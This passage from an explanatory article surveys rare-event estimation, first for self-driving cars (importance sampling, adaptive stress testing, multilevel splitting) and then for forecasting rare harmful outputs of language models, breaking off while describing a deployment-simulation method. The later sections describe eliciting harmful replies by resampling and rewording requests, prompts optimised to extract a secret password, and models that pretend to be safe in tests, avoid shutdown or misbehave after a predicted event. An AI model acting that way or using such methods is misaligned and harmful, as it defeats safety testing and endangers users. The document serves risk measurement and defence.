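Suppose the same car also crashes when the disturbance falls below −4. This happens 32 times in a million, which brings the true crash rate to 35 in a million. A tester who draws from the normal distribution centred on 4.5 will see a value below −4 about once in 10^17 runs. The 510 runs will still give an estimate of 3.4 in a million with an apparent error of 10%, although the true rate is ten times higher.

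The formula is still correct. If the tester repeated the experiment without limit, a crash of the second kind would eventually occur, and its enormous weight would make up for the earlier underestimates. The reported error is small only because it is calculated from the runs that the tester happened to see.

If the tester knows about both kinds of crash, they can draw half of the runs from a distribution centred on −4, and about 810 runs are then enough. If they know about only one kind, some ordinary runs are a useful safeguard, because 100,000 of them would have a 96% chance of producing at least one crash of the other kind.

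### Searching for the likeliest crash

A realistic simulated drive involves thousands of numbers, so the first task is to find the dangerous combinations. Adaptive stress testing searches for them using a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error to maximise a score. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the basic loop. At each time step the program chooses a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the car reacts. The simulator then returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.

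Typically, the program's score is the sum of the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, minus a penalty if the run ends without a crash. The penalty increases with the distance the car kept from other vehicles. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the penalty is large enough, the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a crash scores best.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that this method found several categories of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The results contributed to the case for certifying the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found likelier failures with deep reinforcement learning than with tree search, an older technique.

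Adaptive stress testing does not give a failure rate by itself. In the example with two kinds of crash, a perfect search would return a disturbance of −4, the most probable value at which the car crashes. The tester can centre a sampling distribution there, but the crash rate also depends on every value below −4 and above 4.5.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied adaptive stress testing to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 ordinary runs. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing made it crash in 94.6% of 300 further runs. This rate measures how well the program had learned to cause crashes, not how often the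 truck would crash on the road. The method also tended to produce a single pattern of failure.

They compared it with diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of runs. This produced only nine crashes in 300 runs, but they were more varied and involved noise that was much more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and the other five were failures of its planning software. These crashes still don't give a real-world crash rate, because the researchers set the noise at the limit of what a safety specification might allow instead of measuring it on a real sensor.

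### Reaching a rare crash in stages

Multilevel splitting does estimate a rate, and the tester doesn't need to know in advance where the crashes are. It requires a measure of danger that rises gradually before a crash, such as how close the car came to another vehicle. One common version works as follows:

1. Run a batch of situations drawn in their real proportions, and find the danger level that the worst 10% exceed.
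2. Discard the other 90% and copy the survivors until the batch is full again.
3. Alter each copy at random, in a way that preserves the real proportions, and reject any change that takes it back below the danger level.
4. Find the level that the worst 10% of the new batch exceed, and repeat until a large share of the runs end in a crash.
5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

For the crash with a probability of 3.4 in a million, splitting takes five stages with a probability of 10% each and a last one with a probability of 34%, since 0.1^5 × 0.34 = 3.4 × 10^-6. If all runs were independent, about 28,000 runs would give a relative error of 10%. The real number is higher because copies resemble their originals and altering them takes extra runs. Splitting can also miss a kind of crash that comes without warning, because the early stages may discard the situations that lead to it.

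Sinha and colleagues developed neural bridge sampling to make the stages more efficient. It replaces the hard cut-offs with gradual ones. If d(x) is how far situation x is from a failure, stage k draws situations in proportion to

P(x) × exp(−β × d(x))

where β is zero at the start, which gives ordinary traffic, and increases at each stage until failures are common. The method uses the simulator's gradients, which show what changes would make a situation more dangerous, to generate the next batch. It then estimates the ratio between neighbouring stages through a "bridge", a distribution that lies between them. This works best when the two stages overlap, so a neural network reshapes both to look alike. Multiplying the ratios, and then the share of failures in the last stage with a small correction, gives the failure rate.

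They compared the methods on several simulated systems, giving each method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations. These are the typical relative errors, calculated from their results:

| System | Failure probability | Ordinary sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Car climbing a hill | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
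| Racing program A | 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program B | 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The figures for the racing programs include only random error. Multilevel splitting did worse than ordinary sampling on the hill-climbing car, whose failures occupied a thin, irregular region that the altered copies could not explore well. Engineers had formally verified that car's controller only for starts from rest, and it began to fail when the starting speed varied slightly. The two racing programs had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one failed more than twice as often as the other.

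### Traffic trained to be dangerous

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to complete driving systems. They recreated about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California and surrounded the tested car with five others, driven by neural networks that had learned to imitate human drivers in traffic videos. The simulation could vary the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 parameters of the simulated drivers. They counted a run as a failure if the time left before a collision fell below a threshold.

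To find a good sampling distribution, they used the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of situations, shifts the distribution towards the most dangerous 1%, and repeats. The resulting traffic boxed the car in, and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster. The new distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. They measured danger by the time to collision from the centre of the car, so sideswipes scored as more dangerous than front or rear collisions and turned up often.

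The gain in accuracy was smaller. At the strictest threshold, 100,000 runs with importance sampling gave a rate of 20 in a million with a relative error of 45%, compared with 71% for ordinary sampling. But learning the distribution had already taken 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000). With all 600,000 runs, ordinary sampling would have had an error of roughly 30% to 40%. Importance sampling is therefore more efficient here only if the tester can reuse the distribution or the failure is even rarer.

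Feng, Sun and colleagues reported a much larger gain in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). A run's weight is the product of the ratios P/q at every step, so the estimate from long simulations can depend on a few runs with huge weights. If each step raises the average squared weight by just 10%, 100 steps multiply it by almost 14,000. The researchers avoided this by leaving the traffic natural except at critical moments, when a neural network sets the probability that one vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. The network trains only on those moments, which let it skip more than 99% of time steps.

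The scoring rule penalises the network for crashes with large weights, because they make the estimate less precise, and scores a run without a crash as zero. A network trained only on traffic it generates can therefore improve its score by avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate. In a comparison, a network trained this way underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues instead collected the training data with a fixed policy, in which the chosen vehicle made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

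Ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate on a two-lane highway to within 30%. Simulation with the trained traffic needed about 91,000 runs, or 2,100 times fewer. Across various highways and a German roundabout, the reduction ranged from 940-fold to 2,370-fold.

The abstract gives a gain of 10^3 to 10^5, but the upper figure comes only from test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles. At one track, 156 tests replaced about 25 million, and at the other, 117 replaced about 21 million. The researchers had swapped their traffic model, which was based on driving data, for a simpler one so that a university group could manage the experiment. They expected to need about 10,000 tests with the full model. The evidence therefore supports a gain of about 1,000 to 2,000 for realistic traffic. This leaves out the computation for training on 500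 processor cores, although the same trained traffic also worked for a second driving system without retraining.

Several of the same researchers now propose this approach for independent safety tests. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine an estimate of the overall crash rate with a set of scenarios, each testing one driving skill. In *Part II* (2026), they report that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, had 6 of the 14 skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver.

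*TeraSim* (2025) had estimated one crash every 240 miles for the same system's planning software, which it put at about 2,000 times the human rate. The two crash rates differ by less than 40%, and the rest of the gap between the two comparisons with human drivers comes from different human benchmarks. The *TeraSim* test also gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so it could not reveal crashes caused by perception errors.

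### How errors in simulated traffic affect the crash rate

All these estimates are crash rates in a simulator, and an error in the simulated traffic can matter much more than sampling error. In the earlier example with one kind of crash, if the disturbance really has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the true crash rate is about six times higher than the estimate. If the standard deviation is 0.9, the true rate is about 12 times lower. Additional runs would reduce the sampling error below 10% but would not reduce the error from the simulated traffic.

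Driving data contain plenty of ordinary behaviour but very few crashes, so a traffic model built from them can reproduce realistic driving and still generate crashes at the wrong rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2026. Feng and colleagues treated a simulator built from driving data as representative of real-world safety. They compared their trained traffic with 234 million ordinary simulated runs and found similar crash rates and types. This confirmed that the reweighting worked, but both sets of runs used the same underlying model of drivers, so the comparison could not show whether that model's crash rate was realistic.

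To correct this, they make simulated drivers commit human errors. At each time step, a driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjust the probabilities of different errors until the frequencies of the crash types match real accident statistics. This makes the overall rates more realistic, but the statistics describe crashes between human drivers, who may react differently to a driverless car. The researchers also need other data to test the model, because they have already fitted it to these statistics.

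Simulated drivers can also be too aggressive. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out that simulations of dangerous traffic often leave out how real drivers try to avoid a collision once they notice the risk. A simulator without this response will turn some near misses into crashes. Importance sampling corrects for simulating risky manoeuvres too often, but not for a reaction missing from the traffic model.

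*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check a simulator against road data. It divides the difference between the simulator's estimate and the estimate from road data into chance variation on the road, chance variation in the simulator, and the simulator's bias. More data reduce the chance variation but not the bias, which only a better simulator can reduce.

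In one illustration, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The target is 95% confidence that the road and simulator rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, but the calculated confidence is only 83%. With 4,000 simulated scenarios, it rises to 91%. Engineers then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%), just enough to meet the 95% target. A further 50,000 simulated scenarios put the simulator's near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%, but the exact interval for the road rate, based on 17 near misses, still runs from about 2.0% to 5.4%.

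This check works because near misses are fairly common. If it used crashes instead, a small road sample would usually contain none, and a simulator that also produced none would appear to match. So the researchers also want evidence that the simulator's physical models are sound and that its developers built it carefully. They add that missing a real hazard is much worse than simulating one that never occurs, and that their test does not yet account for this difference.

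A large fleet provides a stronger check on simulated rates of less severe harms. Waymo's record on injury crashes could test a simulated injury rate to within about 15%, but its cars have been in too few fatal crashes to test a simulated death rate that precisely.

### Waymo's use of simulation

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle with three AI systems: a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic. The Critic flags poor driving in records from the road, and Waymo trains the Driver on better alternatives. Waymo then tests the changes in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether they worked. The company releases the new Driver only if a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. All three systems come from the same underlying model, so a hazard that the Driver does not recognise could also be missing from the Simulator or go unnoticed by the Critic. Waymo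 says that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when driving autonomously.

In February, Waymo (2026) announced a new simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. It can create camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data for events the cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, but the announcement gives no failure rates or comparisons with road results. The simulated scenes can help engineers find failures, but to estimate a failure rate, Waymo would also need to know how often each scene occurs on real roads. Its driving records can't provide that frequency for events the cars have never encountered.

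Waymo also tests its software on more ordinary conflicts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026) describes a database of scenarios in which the car must respond to a conflict. Waymo runs these scenarios on a simulator calibrated with the company's own data. After more than ten years of road testing, the company considers the database representative of such conflicts in the areas where it operates. These tests are less suited to mistakes that the car initiates, such as driving into a closed construction zone, as three Waymo cars did in November.

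### What carries over to language models

Reweighting also works for language models, and in one respect it is easier than for cars, because a tester with access to the model's next-token probabilities can calculate exactly how likely each output was. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model's parameters to make a rare behaviour more common, then use importance sampling to estimate its original probability. They tested this on two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and on more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of one in a billion. Multiplying many ratios is still a problem for long outputs. If each token raises the average squared weight by 1%, then 1,000 tokens multiply it by about 21,000.

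Yang and colleagues estimate the risk from randomness in the model's own actions. In real use, much of the variation comes from users, and there is no agreed probability model of what they will write. Traffic simulators can draw on physics, recordings of ordinary driving and national crash statistics, but conversations have no comparable set of constraints and records. A developer could simulate the user with a second language model, whose token probabilities would make the calculation possible, but the result would be the failure rate with simulated users. Real users may deliberately look for weaknesses and share what they find, whereas few drivers try to make a driverless car crash.

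A simpler option is to divide conversations into categories, multiply each category's failure rate by its share of real use, and add up the results. But if a category's true share is ten times what the developer assumed, its contribution to the total is also ten times what the developer calculated, even if the failure rate was measured precisely. Researchers have also applied importance sampling to prompts, and developers can replay recorded conversations instead of modelling users.

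Multilevel splitting and adaptive stress testing would also need a measure of how close a conversation came to causing harm, just as the distance to the nearest vehicle measures how close a car came to crashing. Another language model would probably have to score the conversations, and the search would tend to miss any kind of harm that this model does not detect.

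## Forecasting rare failures of language models

A language model chooses each token of a response at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so it can answer the same prompt safely one time and harmfully the next. A tester cannot tell from one safe response whether the model would fail once in ten attempts or once in a billion. A more informative measure is the elicitation probability, the probability that one fixed prompt makes the model produce a specified bad behaviour. In a test with no failures, some prompts may have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 and others one in a trillion. A developer can use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest in a much larger set of prompts.

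In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B generated the most likely token at every step, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they instead sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. Phi-4 complied with a similar share in the first test, 1.0%, but gave at least one harmful response to only 27% of requests in the second. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) also found that models with similar scores on a conventional safety test can fail at substantially different rates when testers repeat each prompt many times. Broadwater warns that the uncertainty in these rates may be larger than it seems if the repeated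 responses are not fully independent.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extreme value theory is the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Its central result is that, for many different distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of only three standard patterns. Hydrologists use the theory to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, and traffic researchers use it to forecast crashes from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to prompts. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, which increases with p:

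score = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern, one of the three. This means that far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises:

ln(share of prompts above the score) = a × score + b

Here a is negative. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Draw a test set of prompts from the same distribution as the prompts in real use, and measure the elicitation probability of each.
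2. Convert the probabilities to scores and rank them. In a set of 1,000 prompts, the highest score marks roughly the top 0.1%, the second highest the top 0.2%, and so on.
3. Fit a and b to the ten highest scores.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back to a probability.

The case for the Gumbel pattern rests partly on an analogy. Jones and colleagues point out that a model's prediction error shrinks in a regular way with more training, and suggest that drawing more prompts in search of a high elicitation probability is a similar kind of optimisation. A developer has to check whether the scores fall on a line for each model and behaviour.

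Suppose the top 1% of prompts reach an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and the top 0.1% reach 10^-4. The scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so the score rises by 0.41 each time the prompts become ten times rarer. Continuing the line gives the last two rows of this table:

| Share of prompts | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | −2.63 | 10^-6 |
| Top 0.1% | −2.22 | 10^-4 |
| Top 0.01% | −1.81 | 0.2% |
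| Top 0.001% | −1.41 | 1.7% |

The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore 1.7%. The same result follows from the exponents. The step from 10^-6 to 10^-4 reduces the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and each of the next two steps reduces it by a third again, to 2.67 and then 1.78, and 10^-1.78 is about 1.7%. Taking the logarithm twice keeps the forecast below 100%. If the tester had drawn a line through the exponents themselves, the exponents would have been 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the forecast would have been 100% for 100,000 prompts and above 100% for a million.

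Small measurement errors still affect the forecast. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would be about 0.3% if the top 0.1% had reached 3 × 10^-5 instead of 10^-4, and about 6% if they had reached 3 × 10^-4.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, 1.7% in the example. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the tester finds it by starting from the threshold and reading the share off the line. In the example, about one prompt in 2.6 million would exceed 10%.

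Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model gives one response to each of n prompts:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the line in the example holds over its whole range, a response has, on average, about a 1.3 in a million chance of being a failure. A million prompts would then have a 73% chance of producing at least one failure, although the worst of those prompts would have an elicitation probability of only about 6.5%. More than 90% of the risk comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, and a test of 1,000 prompts would miss most of them.

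### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, two models that Anthropic released in 2024, and on the base versions of both. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This probability can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling, which made it practical to check the forecasts. But it does not count responses that convey the same information in different words.

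When forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts were based on 900 prompts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated use of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts were that close.

A simpler forecast, the log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast for the worst ones. It underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they give a developer false confidence.

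| Forecast | Average error, line through the ten highest scores | Average error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

These are geometric averages, calculated from the errors that Jones and colleagues report. For worst-query risk, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average to bring the overall average to 47. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was still less than 2 percentage points.

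A smaller experiment more closely resembled real misuse. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the responses that contained a key term. Forecasts of the worst prompt's elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for uses such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test set made the bad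 answer more likely than the good one. In those cases the method's advantage was smaller, with an average error of 14 points against the baseline's 18. A model's choice between two options may also differ from what it would do as an agent with real tools.

These tests all extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts requires running a billion prompts. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion uses has to extrapolate by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to that scale, but this would require the tail to stay straight over a range that nobody has checked.

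### Why forecasts can be too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real prompts and got less encouraging results. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

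Some of the error is due to chance, because the ten highest scores in a small test set may be unusually high or low. The distribution of this noise differs between models only in scale, and with ten scores the noise makes forecasts too high on average. The usual ranking counts the highest of 1,000 scores as the top 0.1%, but on a logarithmic scale that score typically lies a little further out, so the fitted line rises too quickly. Since the forecasts for toxic prompts were too low, something else must have outweighed this effect.

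The tail may curve. The forecast will be too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line as prompts become rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

A test set may also lack a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts contain text optimised to extract it. A test set of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one of these, but a set of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none, in which case the line describes only the ordinary prompts. A better curve would not solve this, because the scores of ordinary prompts may provide very little information about those of the rare kind.

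### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a pool of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without safeguards, the forecast error fell sharply while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any part of an update directed at raising a prompt's risk score.

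This training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with traps, so the errors themselves shrank by factors of roughly 8 and 4. Ordinary safety training, which tries to lower the risk, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6 in the password game but 15 in the maze, so the new method had a clear advantage only in the password game. The researchers also designed both tests so that a rare, dangerous kind of input would usually be missing from the test set.

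The results on real prompts were more modest. In the first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts, the training ruined the models' replies. A version that changes the model as little as possible left the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts not used in training.

Training a model to score well on a safety measure can make the measure less trustworthy. The password score, for example, depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could improve its score by leaking the password later in the reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token, and the trained model leaked it in none. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it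 is unclear whether the method would work on a frontier model.

### Measuring the risk of a single prompt

All these forecasts start from elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when they are low. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by measuring the probability of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response.

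Like Yang and colleagues, they first create an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful responses more often. They do this by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They checked their results against 10,000 ordinary responses per prompt, which is too few to confirm their lowest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion.

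The method requires access to the model's weights, which its developer has. It also relies on another model to judge which responses are harmful. The researchers tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering. They explain how to extend it to longer conversations, which would require a simulated user.

Angell and colleagues also asked another model to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. The failure probability for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk from everyone who might ask for the same thing.

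The full set of 7,725 rewordings did allow useful forecasts. The researchers used a random 30% of them to predict the worst prompt in the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. This was easier than forecasting for real use because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. The split was also random, so rewordings of the same request would usually have been in both groups.

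*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model and is closer to multilevel splitting. It pauses many responses at set points as the model writes them, and uses the model's internal activations to group them by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It then copies responses in the rare groups that seem more likely to fail, drops some from the common groups, and adjusts the responses' weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. Because every token comes from the original model, a tester who later changes the definition of harm can reuse the same responses. But the method estimates the risk of one prompt at a time, so a developer still needs a representative set of prompts.

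### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

A different approach is to estimate the share of all prompts that lead to a particular output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this in a simple setting where they could check the answers. They used three very small models that always output the most likely next token, and generated random prompts from eight precisely defined distributions. They then estimated how often a given token would come next, for tokens with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts, but they allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

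Two of their methods search for prompts that produce the token and apply importance sampling. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, does not need to find such a prompt. It records the model's final activations for the 65,000 prompts, splits each set of activations into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. The estimate is the share of these roughly 4.3 billion artificial examples that would produce the token, assuming the two parts are independent.

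All three methods did better than ordinary sampling, and the searches did best. But a search that finds no suitable prompt gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates before scoring them, partly to remove the zeros. They fitted the adjustment using true probabilities that a developer would not have.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that searches often give the rarest outputs an estimated probability of zero, while quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate their probability. They developed a form of multilevel splitting that works on the model's activations instead of its prompts. This method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because its errors were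 usually overestimates. For a catastrophic harm, a developer may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate the risk.

These experiments are still far from real use. Developers can easily block a single dangerous token, and Wu and Hilton say the harms people worry about involve long responses or actions in the world. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) offers methods for rare properties of whole responses, but according to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of stories written by a small model, not safety failures.

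Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on a more practical task in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where "five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered on a few values. On one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

Their method combines importance sampling with the cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues used for simulated traffic, to concentrate testing on the values that appear in failures. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision. The typical saving was about fivefold, and on some problems there was almost none. The method works poorly when failures are spread evenly over many inputs.

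Despite its name, the study gives precise estimates mostly for failure rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, which are 10 to 100 times the 0.001% that five nines allows. The researchers left out combinations of model and problem that had too few failures to analyse. This is a serious limitation when a system has no recorded failures, because researchers cannot use the method to learn where failures cluster until they have found some.

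### Estimating risk without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate the risk of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an input that causes it. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that testers may never find such an input, because there are far too many possible inputs to search. Users may find one after release by trying things the testers did not consider or by searching with more resources. A model only pretending to be safe might also recognise most tests and behave well in them.

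The probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but the outputs behave as if they were random, so the probability that a random input produces that string is about 1 in 2^256.

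The Alignment Research Center hopes to do something similar by examining a model's internal structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^-40. But if one unusual situation activates all 20, the true probability could be as high as 1%. The group describes this kind of error in its own approach, using the example of a network that compares a value with a copy of itself. The two always match, but a method that doesn't keep the information that they are copies gives a 50% chance of a match.

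A rough estimate could still be useful if it showed a large difference in risk between a safe model and a dangerous one. The group argues that a model is extremely unlikely to carry out a complex catastrophic action by accident, so one that sometimes does so deliberately would have a much higher probability of catastrophe than a safe model. But making the estimate still requires an automatic way to recognise a catastrophic action, which nobody has yet built. The group's methods had also not outperformed importance sampling when it published its argument in 2024. For now, finding failures or near-failures is the better-supported way to estimate the risk.

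### Users who adapt

Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in real use come independently from the same distribution as the test prompts. This is a reasonable starting point for accidental failures, where users are not looking for a weakness. It is much less realistic for misuse, because a real attacker can learn from the model's refusals. Yet most of the evidence for the method comes from misuse prompts, which were written by a program that did not learn from refusals.

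The simplest way to adapt is to send the same prompt again. In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 prompts had an elicitation probability of 1.7%. The formula for aggregate risk counts one response to that prompt, but someone who sends it 100 times has an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful response. If that person shares the prompt online, it may make up a large share of later attempts, although it was only one of the 100,000 prompts in the developer's test.

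Attackers can also improve a prompt step by step, keeping the changes that bring it closer to success, until they reach prompts that random sampling would almost never produce. The rewordings studied by Angell and colleagues suggest that even someone without a clever strategy could greatly increase their chances of success by asking the same question in several ways.

New kinds of input are a problem for forecasting even when nobody is attacking the model. A developer might add a new tool or release the model in another language, and people may start using it for tasks that were not possible before. Suppose a new kind of prompt makes up one in a million uses and causes a failure half the time. A test set drawn before the change could not contain any of these prompts, but in a billion uses they would cause about 500 failures.

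Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two prompt distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst prompts, if the number of uses is large enough. A very small share of prompts has little effect on the overall similarity but can determine the worst case. In one version of the password game, they drew the test set only from the mildest family of attacks and the simulated real use from the other families, and the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. Training the model on the same mismatch reduced the error about as much as before, but this required examples of the stronger attacks, and a developer has no examples of attacks that nobody has invented yet.

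One partial solution, suggested by the Alignment Research Center, is to treat a red team (a group that tries to make the model fail) as a random process that generates prompts. The developer can then estimate how likely the red team is to succeed, even if it has not succeeded so far. The estimate applies to attackers with similar skills and resources, and more capable attackers could be much more likely to succeed.

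Wu and Hilton suggest making the test distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive. A failure probability above zero on that distribution would show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in real use. The Alignment Research Center describes a case that would defeat many such efforts, in which a deceptive model misbehaves only after a particular event that it predicts but the testers cannot foresee or imitate.

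For ordinary use, a developer can make the forecast more accurate by drawing test prompts from recent conversations and repeating the forecast as use changes. Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, which could show that a failure is becoming more likely before one occurs. Neither measure would give much warning of an attack that spreads within hours.

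## Replaying real conversations to predict a model's behaviour

A company with a popular chatbot can draw a large supply of realistic test prompts from people's conversations with its current model. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in real past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

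### How Deployment Simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
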